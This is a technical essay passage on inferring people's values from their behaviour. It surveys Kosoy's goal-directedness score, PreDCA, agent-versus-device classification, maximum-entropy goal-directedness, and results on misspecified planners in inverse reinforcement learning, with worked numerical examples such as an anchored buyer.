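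Even as a measure of structure, epiplexity does not show what the structure is useful for, and according to the paper, high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, make this precise for an approximation to epiplexity that takes little enough computation to use as a training goal. They construct two encodings of the same inputs that get identical scores, even though a simple classifier can label every input correctly from one and do no better than chance from the other.

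Vivekananda and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained networks on 1.28 million photographs. An observer's error in predicting the encoding fell by 84 percent for one network and 19 percent for another. Yet the more predictable encoding was worse for recognising what the photographs showed, with 3.3 percent accuracy against 7.0 percent. Both accuracies are low because training was brief. The comparison was possible only because people had already labelled the photographs.

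## Scoring a goal by how much behaviour it explains for its length

A score that also depends on the reward function can rank one compatible planner-reward pair above another, which epiplexity and the other measures so far cannot do. Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed the sophisticated core, based such a score on the observation that some goals are short to state but hard to achieve. If someone's behaviour serves such a goal well, the goal explains a lot of the behaviour for its length. Kosoy presents it as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, and it is the most direct attempt to get round their result with algorithmic information.

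### Kosoy's definition

A utility function U gives a number between 0 and 1 to each complete history of a person's actions and observations. It does the work of a reward function added up over time. A prior ζ describes what the person believes about the environment before seeing any of it. Together, U and ζ determine how much utility a policy can expect. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some ζ and U such that every policy π′ that expects at least as much utility as π satisfies

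C(π′) ≥ D(ζ0 || ζ) + C(U) + g.

C(π′) is the complexity of a policy that matches the person's performance. C(U) is the complexity of the goal, and D(ζ0 || ζ) is the distance between the person's beliefs and a standard simplicity prior, ζ0. Suppose C(U) and D(ζ0 || ζ) add up to 2,000 bits, and the simplest policy that does as well as the person has a complexity of 50,000 bits. Then g is 48,000 bits, the amount by which achieving the goal is more complex than stating it.

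The unbounded version of the definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, for C. The bounded version also counts the time and memory needed to run a program and to prepare it beforehand, as in training a neural network. Kosoy gives each resource a weight and takes the logarithm of the times, so that a brute-force search over n bits counts about as much as storing n bits.

The distance D is infinite if ζ rules out anything possible under ζ0, so the person must keep an open mind. Kosoy also meant D to exclude contrived beliefs, since we could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects a disaster after doing anything else. As written, however, D can stay small even when the person is confident of being in a peculiar world. Suppose a policy consists of 1,000 arbitrary yes-or-no answers. Let ζ give a weight of 3/4 to a world where any other answer sets off an alarm, and 1/4 to ζ0.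 The distance is then at most log 4, or 2 bits. If U is 1 when the alarm stays silent and 0 otherwise, this policy has an expected utility of at least 3/4, and changing any answer lowers this to at most 1/4. Any policy that does as well must therefore give the same 1,000 answers, so answers chosen by coin toss score nearly 1,000 bits of intelligence.

A later version by Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, avoids this problem. The prior must now be the simplicity prior ζ_M of some programming language M, and the score subtracts the complexity of the language:

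g(π) = the largest value, over all U and M, of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

The minimum is over the policies π′ that do at least as well as π. A language that made the alarm world likely would have to contain the 1,000 answers, so its added length would offset the amount it explained.

### When the best policy is easy to describe

Kosoy at first thought that description length alone could not work. If a program can find the best policy for U and ζ by exhaustive search, then "the best policy for U and ζ" is itself a short description, and

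K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c,

where c is the length of the search routine. For perfect chess, the score therefore can't exceed the few hundred bits of the search routine, and the same limit applies to noughts and crosses.

Penalising computation helps, as it did with logical depth, but the result depends on the size of the penalty. At one bit per doubling of the running time, perfect play by a search of 10^120 steps is penalised by only about 400 bits. At 10,000 bits per doubling, the penalty is about four million bits, and ways of playing well that need less computation may then determine the score.

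Kosoy later realised that the unbounded version makes sense after all. The simplicity prior mixes only computable worlds, but no program can compute the mixture. The best policy for such a prior can therefore be uncomputable, in which case no computable policy does as well and g is infinite. Kosoy calls such a policy perfectly goal-directed. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises its expected reward under this prior.

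A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that an excellent optimiser can still score badly because its program is short. A short program can approximate AIXI very closely if it runs for long enough, and it can specify an enormous running time briefly by using a fast-growing function such as Ackermann's. Kosoy agreed, and expects the unbounded version to be only a toy model for a later one that counts computation.

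### The degenerate pairs fail the test

The definition handles the degenerate pairs much better than a simplicity prior does. Suppose a skilled person's beliefs are held fixed and their policy has a complexity of a million bits. The intended goal takes 5,000 bits to state, and the simplest policy that serves it as well as theirs does takes 800,000. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

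| Utility function | Bits to state it | Simplest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 5,000 | 800,000 | 795,000 |
| Follow this exact policy | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | About 0 |
| Zero everywhere | 10 | 10 | About 0 |
| Avoid following this policy | 1,000,000 | 10 | About −1,000,000 |
| Reverse of the intended goal | 5,000 | 10 | About −5,000 |

The greedy pair copies the policy into the utility function, which makes the goal as long as the behaviour it explains. If utility is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well, including one that always takes the first available action. If the utility function's signs are reversed, the person is extremely incompetent by its standard, since almost any simple policy would do better.

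One commenter doubted that any score could be large. A short wrapper turns a policy into a utility function that rewards it, so any compression of that utility function also compresses the policy. Kosoy replied that this is true of a utility function built this way, which therefore scores about zero, but that other utility functions can be far simpler than the policy. Changing the programming language changes the score by at most a constant, so it would not erase a lead of 795,000 bits.

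### The competence assumption

The last two rows of the table fail because the definition does not allow for a planner that works against its own reward. It counts policies that do *at least* as well as the person. Counting policies that do *at most* as well instead gives an equally precise measure in which the intended goal and its reverse swap scores. No observation of the person could determine which measure to use. Kosoy's definition makes the choice by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

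This competence assumption is plausible but normative, like the earlier assumption that people serve their own values better than chance, so the definition does not contradict the impossibility theorem. The definition still excludes the greedy pair, which neither competence nor simplicity does alone, because it requires competence at a goal much shorter than any policy that achieves it.

How well the assumption fits real people depends on what their errors are like. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats irrationality as a mixture of limited computing power or information, errors that fade under suitable conditions, and random noise. Kosoy reasons that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and usually change it once they learn about it. A bias that persists after someone learns about it fits this account less well. Kosoy also argues that asking whether an AI is good or safe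 presupposes that people have more or less definite values. This may be only approximately true, but so is the claim that the sun has a centre of mass, and astronomers use that concept successfully.

### Do intelligent agents have definite goals?

Excluding the degenerate pairs would not be enough if many reasonable utility functions had high scores too. Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. More exactly, the conjecture was that if two explanations, (U, ζ) and (V, η), both give a policy an intelligence of at least g, and g is large enough, then acting optimally on the second loses almost nothing by the standards of the first. This would limit the regret of a machine that picked the wrong explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this regret cannot be limited without further assumptions.

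A commenter objected that the conjecture would not show how to infer U, because two different utility functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the aim was to produce behaviour that serves the unknown U, which might not require identifying U. When the person already acts optimally, a machine can copy them. Kosoy hoped to extend this to people who do the best they can with limited computing power, so that a machine with more power could do better on their behalf. Kosoy added that the formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work.

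The 2023 article instead conjectures that if AIXI would follow the same policy for two computable utility functions, then near any given history, one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A reader raised the example of a strange Go position that never arises under good play, where changing the utility from −1 to −1.01 should not affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated, since a utility function can drop to zero after an action that the policy never takes. Another reader found two utility functions that differ even along the path that the policy takes, though the policy in that example is too simple to count as highly intelligent.

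Differences off the path matter because a machine with more options than the person could take exactly the actions that the person never takes. Another problem is that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expects the inference to become exact only as g grows without limit. In that limit, the person already acts optimally, so a machine cannot improve on what they do. At any finite g, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it better. To get around this, Kosoy proposes giving the machine an advantage that the person lacks, such as more possible actions or faster hardware.

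### Using the score to find a user's goals

Kosoy built the score into PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for a safe AI, and later renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation. The AI first looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing. It works out which precursor is its user, infers the user's utility function and pursues it. It considers the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

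The inference gives each utility function a probability proportional to

2^−K(U) / q(U),

where q(U) is the chance that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well as the user. Taking logarithms gives a score of log 1/q(U) − K(U). As before, a goal does well if it is short and the user is unusually good at achieving it.

The inferred goal depends heavily on what "randomly chosen" means. One commenter suggested that if it means a uniform distribution over all sequences of actions, then with enough actions the machine would conclude that the user's only goal was to act just as an exact copy of their own brain would.

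Suppose, for example, that the user faces N yes-or-no choices and picks the better option nine times out of ten. About one random sequence in 2^(0.53N) does at least as well by the intended goal, but only one in 2^N matches the user's choices exactly. The goal of copying the brain therefore explains about 0.47 bits more than the intended goal with each choice, while its length stays the same. If the brain takes a billion bits to describe, copying it becomes the better explanation after about two billion choices. A complete policy could include that many, because it also covers situations that the user never meets.

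A simplicity prior over policies removes this problem. The chance of drawing the user's exact policy is then about 2^−K(π), so the brain-copying goal gains only as many bits as it loses for its length. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a variant of the score that uses such a prior.

### The anchor becomes a value

The anchored buyer is a smaller example of the same failure. The buyer names prices around $18.75 + s/4 with a scatter of $5, although the keyboard's intended value is $25. Suppose that a random policy names any whole-dollar price up to $99 with equal probability, and that utility falls with the square of the distance between the price and the keyboard's value.

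If the value is $25, the average squared distance is 114.6, of which 25 comes from the scatter and 89.6 from the anchor. If the value is $18.75 + s/4, the average is 25. In a long record, the utility function that includes the anchor therefore gains about 1.1 bits per purchase over the $25 one, which is half the base-2 logarithm of 114.6/25. Stating the anchor takes 20 bits, so this function overtakes the $25 one after about 19 purchases. It overtakes a constant value of $31.13 after about 25 purchases, the same number as in the two-part code.

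From then on, the inferred utility function counts the pull towards s as part of what the buyer wants. A machine that shops for this buyer will pay $30 for the keyboard whenever the digits are 80, because it calculates that the keyboard is worth $38.75 to the buyer. The error arises because the planner is fixed and can only add random scatter, so any regularity in the prices has to be encoded in the values once doing so saves enough bits.

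Kosoy's main definition is more cautious. A policy's score cannot exceed the policy's complexity by more than a constant, and the buyer's whole rule takes about 60 bits to describe. No goal can therefore score highly, so the definition is inconclusive when applied to the purchases alone.

We could look at the buyer's whole life instead, where some ambitious goal has a high score. Adding the anchor to that goal lengthens it by 20 bits. It also makes a policy that does as well up to 20 bits longer, because such a policy may now have to follow the anchor too. Calling the anchor a value therefore doesn't raise the score, which is an advantage of this definition over a fixed planner. But the two goals' scores differ by about 20 bits at most, and perhaps only by the constants. Kosoy counts every utility function that scores close to the highest as a candidate, so both goals remain candidates. Kosoy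 has suggested that a machine might settle such ambiguity arbitrarily or by avoiding risk, but an arbitrary choice could leave the buyer with a machine that overpays for years.

### Agents and devices

We could first ask whether a system has a goal at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two types of description of a system's behaviour. A device reacts to its inputs according to a fixed rule, while an agent pursues a goal. The method starts with even odds and updates them according to how well each type of description predicts what the system does. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground does not explain its parabolic path. A network that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal can be stated briefly, while its weights are a vast list of numbers.

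They tested the idea on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device reacts to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. The agent takes a best step with probability 1 − ε and errs otherwise, and the method averages over all values of ε. The table gives each description's penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the description gave to the path, so lower is better.

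| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

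On the straight path to the magenta balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that took 66 steps also counts as an agent under this method, though an imperfect one.

But the planner is one of the experimenters' assumptions. For the path that changes direction, they let agents switch goals. Without that, the agent's penalty rises from 30.3 to 92.1 and the method classifies the triangle as a device. The method also treats the 30 extra steps to the blue balloon as errors, though a walker might have enjoyed the detour. The candidates did not include a triangle that wants to avoid the magenta balloon but is bad at it.

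If the list of devices contained every program, weighted by simplicity, the comparison would have the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's conversions between pairs. A device can contain an interpreter that reads a goal and plans for it, so describing an agent as a device makes the description longer by at most the length of that interpreter. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed a constant. Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior for devices, which penalises them for planning time. Agents would not be penalised for theirs, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose doubling the penalty for the length of the goal, which might restore a sensible balance but has no deeper justification.

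### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a forum post, proposes a score that is closer to Kosoy's than it first appears. An agent's telos is the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function for which that behaviour is optimal, plus a constant. To keep the zero utility function from scoring best, the post adds a *specification cost*, the number of bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from all those that are optimal for the utility function. Every behaviour is optimal for the zero utility function, so its specification cost is nearly the full complexity of the behaviour.

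This is a two-part code with a goal as its model. Let P(U) be the probability that a random program behaves optimally for U. The specification cost is then K(π) − log 1/P(U), up to a constant. Subtracting this cost and K(U) from K(π) leaves

log 1/P(U) − K(U),

again up to a constant. This is the PreDCA score with a simplicity prior over policies, except that it requires perfect optimality instead of performance at least as good as the person's.

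That difference matters for people because someone who makes a single mistake is no longer optimal for the intended goal. Only utility functions that count the mistake as desirable then fit their behaviour. A paperclip maximiser would have an enormous telos and a pocket calculator almost none. The post places humans somewhere in between because human goals can't be stated briefly. This may instead be because the score has to count all of a person's errors as goals, which makes their goals look longer than they are.

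A commenter on the post described an agent that moves endlessly from state A to B, B to C and C back to A. No ranking of the three states makes every move an improvement. The post's author replied that a utility function over entire histories can assign higher utility to those in which the agent follows this rule. This is the greedy pair again, and the commenter complained that fitting a utility function to past observations in this way predicts nothing new.

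A proposal from 2025 reverses the order and measures intelligence first. It defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it acquires things useful for almost any goal, such as energy. Whatever distinguishes equally intelligent agents is then a candidate for their goals. This avoids guessing a utility function at the start, but it prejudges some disputed cases. A very impatient agent gathers few resources and so counts as unintelligent, whether its impatience is a failure of planning or a real preference for having things now.

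### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) drop the length penalty and score a goal only by how well it predicts behaviour. For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random policy that achieves that level. In the decision processes used here, these policies follow the Boltzmann rule with different amounts of noise. A policy's *maximum entropy goal-directedness* is the accuracy of the best prediction from these policies minus the accuracy of guessing uniformly.

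Suppose a mouse has to go left or right to find cheese, and chooses the correct side 80 percent of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, using natural logarithms, and a uniform guess has −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of finding it, because a negative rationality parameter predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could multiply the score by −1 whenever the mouse does worse than chance. This change of sign expresses the competence assumption, and somebody has to add it by hand.

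Without a penalty for length, the measure needs another way to exclude the greedy pair, because every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues exclude actions and define goals only over chosen variables, such as the resulting states. The result for the anchored buyer depends on which variables are chosen. If goals can depend on the digits s as well as on the purchase, the best-fitting goal includes the anchor. Otherwise, the measure treats the anchor as noise.

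One of their experiments shows that the best-fitting goal can differ from the true one. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the region from one square to as many as four. As the task became easier, the agent's score for its true reward fell, because more policies would have done well, but its score for the best goal in a broad class stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it had optimised.

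In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) generalise this worry. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it within a certain time. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path serves the goal of finding it equally well. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples support a narrower conclusion, since the score is definite once someone has chosen the planner and the list of possible goals. But behaviour does not determine either choice, and inferring values depends on both.

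Later work tries to relax the assumption of competence by measuring ability separately. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that estimates an agent's abilities in controlled tests, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), this measure differs from plain performance in language models and gives consistent results across tasks. The paper's own method assesses actions relative to the agent's beliefs, because an agent with an inaccurate map can look aimless even when it is pursuing its goal sensibly.

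Separating ability from effort in this way could also help with people. A buyer who anchors on every product, even those with a known resale price, would show a limited ability to ignore irrelevant numbers. But the controlled test measures ability only if the buyer is trying to name the resale price, and the experimenter has to assume that they are.

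## Assuming part of the planner, across many people and tasks

So far, the observer has explained one person's behaviour at a time. But Ariely and colleagues could detect anchoring only by comparing many students, and people may resemble one another more in how they err than in what they want. An observer could therefore assume that everyone has the same planner and only their rewards differ. This assumption restricts the form of the explanation, but the observer doesn't have to specify in advance which biases exist.

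### Pooling a hundred people

Suppose we know the policies of 100 people, and we explain them with one planner and 100 reward functions, each written as a separate program. Suppose also that a shared feature of their behaviour, such as the pull towards an irrelevant number, takes 20 bits to describe. Putting it in the planner adds 20 bits, while putting it in the rewards adds 2,000 because we have to write it 100 times. The shortest code therefore puts the feature in the planner, and a simplicity prior favours that choice by 2^1980 to 1.

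By contrast, a feature that only one person has adds 20 bits if it is put in that person's reward, but about 27 if it is put in the planner, because the planner must also specify which of the 100 people it applies to.

| Feature | Who has it | Bits in the planner | Bits in the rewards | Shortest code treats it as | Most people would call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards an irrelevant number | Everyone | 20 | 2,000 | Planning | A bias |
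| Aversion to pain | Everyone | 20 | 2,000 | Planning | A value |
| Belief that a losing streak must end | One person | 27 | 20 | A value | A bias |
| Passion for opera | One person | 27 | 20 | A value | A value |

The code sorts features by how many people have them, so it misclassifies two of the four. A machine that acted to maximise the resulting rewards would take the gambler to the casino. It would also treat avoiding pain as a mistake that everybody makes, and would have no reason to pay for an anaesthetic.

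Pooling does help rule out the greedy and indifferent pairs. Suppose there are 100 people, and each person's policy takes a million bits to describe, of which 900,000 are the same for everyone. The greedy pair copies the whole policy into each person's reward, so it needs 100 million bits. A code with the common part in the planner needs 900,000 + 100 × 100,000 bits, or 10.9 million. The indifferent pair fails because a single planner that ignores its input would give all 100 people the same policy.

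Assuming one simple planner for everyone doesn't rule out the pair with reversed signs, since we can still reverse the planner and the sign of every reward. But we would have to reverse everyone's reward or nobody's, so one reliable fact about what one person wants would settle the sign for all of them. With 100 separate planners, we would have to settle the sign for each person separately.

These results depend on writing each reward separately. If the rewards may share code, we can write the aversion to pain once and have all 100 rewards refer to it. It then takes about 20 bits whether we put it in the planner or in the rewards. The same is true of the anchor, so code length no longer shows which of them belongs in the planner and which in the rewards. The greedy pair is also short enough to be a candidate again, because its rewards can share the common 900,000 bits, which brings its total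 to only about 10.9 million.

The joint Kolmogorov complexity of 100 rewards allows this kind of sharing automatically. Forbidding it requires the additional assumption that people share a way of planning but not their wants. We could instead allow sharing and add a penalty for it, but the size of the penalty would then determine what counts as a value.

### Writing particular biases into the planner

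An observer can specify the form of the biases instead of using code length to find the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for their toy town, where a walker sets out for a vegetarian cafe and ends up in a donut store. They gave each restaurant one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut could be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards.

Suppose a donut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, while a meal at the cafe is worth nothing on arrival and 5 a step later. The walker is a hyperbolic discounter, who divides a reward d steps away by 1 + d. At the start, the donut store is 4 steps away and the cafe is 6. The donut is then worth 6/5 − 4/6 (about 0.53) and the cafe 5/8 (about 0.63), so the walker heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, with the cafe still 2 steps away, the donut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the cafe 5/4 = 1.25. A naive walker, who did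 not foresee this change, goes in, while a sophisticated walker foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

The program tries many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and weights each by how well it predicts the walker's steps. Often this narrows down the combinations but leaves more than one. For example, if the walker takes the long route to the cafe and passes a closed noodle shop, they may have been avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

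Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the same paths. In one experiment, 120 people saw the walker go to the cafe twice, then rated explanations of a further trip. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, above a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. In another, 31 people explained the naive path and 40 explained the sophisticated one, all without any background. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest. In a third, 50 people saw the three episodes in which the walker chose donuts twice. 54 percent thought the walker preferred the cafe, and the program gave that preference a probability of 0.59. The margin of error was 7 points, so the 54 percent is hard to distinguish from an even split.

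Since the walker was fictional, these experiments could test only whether the program's interpretations of behaviour match people's. The program separates value from bias by treating the undiscounted rewards as what the walker wants and discounting as an error. If the walker does care more about the present than the future, and would say so on reflection, a machine that relied on the program would keep bringing the walker salad when the walker wanted a donut.

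The list of biases may also omit the one that explains the behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

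### What a wrong planner does to the inferred reward

*Human irrationality* measured the damage with simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. An optimal planner sets a state's value to the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Each simulated bias changed one part of this calculation. For example, people with an illusion of control overestimate the chance of the most likely outcome. The simulation raised each probability to a power n and rescaled the results to sum to 1, so with n = 2, chances of 80 and 20 percent become about 94 and 6 percent.

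Treating such people as noisily rational could be worse than just keeping the prior. But an observer who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. The researchers used simulated people because they needed to know the true rewards to measure the error.

A bias can even make values easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, an observer who learns nothing has an average loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The loss was 1.383 when the driver planned seven steps ahead, because the driver merged into traffic similarly under all four rewards. It fell to 0.690 when the driver planned only three steps ahead. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed the preference. The observer could use this only because it had the right model of the driver's short-sightedness.

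Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly when assuming the wrong planner is harmless. Let g be the person's real planner and f the one the observer assumes. A person with true reward R follows the policy g(R), so with unlimited data the observer settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The definition counts f as robust to the error if R′ always ranks all policies in the same order as R. A weaker version requires only that R and R′ have the same best policies.

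*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the stricter condition, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong noise parameter. Under the weaker condition, it also tolerates any planner that gives every action some chance of being chosen and the best actions the highest chance. The model of a perfectly optimal person tolerates essentially no error under either condition. Even under the weaker condition, the Boltzmann model fails to tolerate many real biases, because they make a mistake the most likely action. The smoker who wishes to quit usually smokes, and the anchored buyer usually buys the $30 keyboard after hearing the digits 80.

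A slightly wrong discount rate is enough to break both guarantees. Suppose a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, and the observer assumes that γ is 0.99 when it is really 0.95. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without changing behaviour, where Φ is the potential, s the current state and s′ the next. The observer therefore cannot tell a reward R from R + 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and may infer either. But at the person's actual rate, the term that leaves behaviour unchanged is 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the remaining 0.04Φ(s′) acts as a bonus for arriving in s′. If Φ is 1,000 at the donut store, the inferred reward contains an imaginary bonus of 40 for going there, and nothing in the person's behaviour limits how large Φ can be.

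Hong and Bhatia are more hopeful, since their bound ties the error in the reward to the divergence between the assumed policy and the real one. For a wrong discount rate, they show that this divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

The bound shrinks in proportion to the error in γ, but it can be so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.95, the bound is 800.

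The two results differ mainly because Hong and Bhatia assume that a single reward fits the data best. In their experiments, the reward had only one unknown number, such as the position of a landing pad, so no shaping terms could be added to it. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many rewards fit equally well. They also point out that two rewards can be close by Hong and Bhatia's distance measure and still be very different.

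Hong and Bhatia's bound also requires that when a change in the reward makes an action less attractive, a further change in the same direction doesn't make it attractive again. Without this condition, a tiny quirk can completely mislead an observer. Suppose people choose a number between 0 and 1, and the only recorded choice is 0.9. An observer who assumes people are noisily rational will infer that they like high numbers. But people who like low numbers might feel compelled to pick numbers extremely close to 0.9. If that range is narrow enough, the compulsion hardly changes their overall behaviour, but it makes them by far the most likely to choose 0.9. Hong and Bhatia consider such cases contrived, and found nothing similar in their experiments.

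In one of those experiments, ten real people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. They tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate them and mixed it in increasing proportions with a near-optimal player. As the mixture became more like the volunteers, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell. The researchers could measure this error because they had placed the pad and told the volunteers to land on it.

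### Adjusting how much to trust each choice

Observers can also keep the noisily rational model and estimate its noise parameter from data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) recommends doing this separately for each kind of feedback, since demonstrating a task may be much harder than comparing two options. It finds that overestimating people's rationality can badly damage reward learning, and that estimating the parameter helps even when people have systematic biases.

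This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong noise parameter does no harm, because their result assumes the observer knows the complete policy. An observer who has seen only a few of someone's choices and overestimates their rationality will treat mistakes as deliberate.

Horter and colleagues lower the parameter for comparisons that a second language model judges to be biased, so separating value from bias depends on that model. If it shares the raters' bias towards long answers, it will miss that bias, and if it mistakes a real preference for a bias, training will give that preference too little weight.

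Treating a comparison as noisier also reduces its influence without changing which answer it favours. If raters choose the longer of two answers twice as often as the shorter, the Boltzmann formula gives the longer one a value 0.69 higher with α = 1 and 6.9 higher with α = 0.1. So if every comparison of these answers is biased, and there are enough of them, lowering α makes the observer overestimate the longer answer even more. The method needs some unbiased comparisons that are relevant to the same question.

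### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner as well as the rewards. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, which let them pool across tasks instead of people, with one planner and a separate reward for each task.

They noted that this assumption does not exclude the reversed pair, so they tried adding one of two further assumptions. In one version, they assumed that people are close to optimal. They first trained a neural network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour. In the other version, they assumed that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. They learned the planner from those tasks, then held it fixed while inferring the rewards in the rest.

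They tested both on simulated walkers in random 14-by-14 mazes, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. There were 12 types of walker, including optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolic ones, each with and without random noise. Each method was given 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine collected when it planned with the inferred rewards, and how often each method predicted an optimal walker's moves after the walls had changed.

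| Method | Share of maximum reward, average over all walkers | Correct predictions of an optimal walker's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

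The last method predicted the moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. A method that is free to adjust both the planner and the reward can fit behaviour very well without identifying what people want, so its accurate predictions are not evidence that the reward is right.

With either added assumption, learning the planner gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the Boltzmann planner. But the neural network planned imperfectly, which lost about as much as the flexibility gained. When the walkers were optimal, an exact planning method collected 98.1 percent of the maximum, compared with 86.9 percent for the network that had learned from known rewards. When the walkers were biased but made no random errors, the exact method still collected between 87.5 and 98.9 percent, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal.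 But it collected only 8.7 percent when otherwise optimal walkers made random errors.

Shah and colleagues drew the rewards at random, so the walkers had no value that appeared in every maze. Real people have some values that persist across tasks. If someone avoids pain in all of 8,000 tasks, the method may put that aversion in the planner, for the same reason as before. Knowing the rewards in some tasks would help, provided that whoever supplied them included pain.

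Known rewards can settle which planner describes the anchored buyer, a question that description length left open. The buyer's average price for a keyboard is $18.75 + s/4, and three simple planners explain it equally well, but they imply that the keyboard is worth $25, $31.13 and $18.75 to the buyer. Suppose the same buyer also bids for a gift voucher that we know is worth $40 to them.

| Planner | Value of the keyboard | Predicted average bid for the voucher |
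|---|---|---|
| Moves a quarter of the way towards s | $25 | $30 + s/4 |
| Adds a quarter of the difference between s and 49.5 | $31.13 | $27.63 + s/4 |
| Adds a quarter of s | $18.75 | $40 + s/4 |

If the bids average $30 + s/4, the keyboard is worth $25. The voucher also rules out the explanation that the buyer is accurate and likes high digits, because we stipulated that the voucher is worth $40 whatever the digits are.

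The inference fails if the buyer plans differently for the two products. Anyone can read the value printed on a voucher, so the digits might have no effect on bids for it. The observer would then learn that the buyer's planner is accurate, apply that planner to the keyboard, and wrongly conclude that the buyer values keyboards more when the digits are high. Such a difference in planning is plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann note that anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks.

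The assumption that people are close to optimal fails in a different way, because it starts the search near the reward that would make the observed behaviour sensible. For someone who smokes every day and wants to quit, that reward includes a liking for smoking, and the search can fit the behaviour well without moving away from that reward.

### Assuming that errors save effort

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general principle, resource rationality, in place of both a list of biases and an unrestricted planner. According to this theory, much behaviour that looks irrational makes good use of limited time and computing power. For example, habits save people from planning every action, and people may overestimate the chance of extreme events because they judge by a few remembered cases. An observer who accepts the theory can predict biases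 that nobody has listed yet and give more weight to choices that people thought about for longer.

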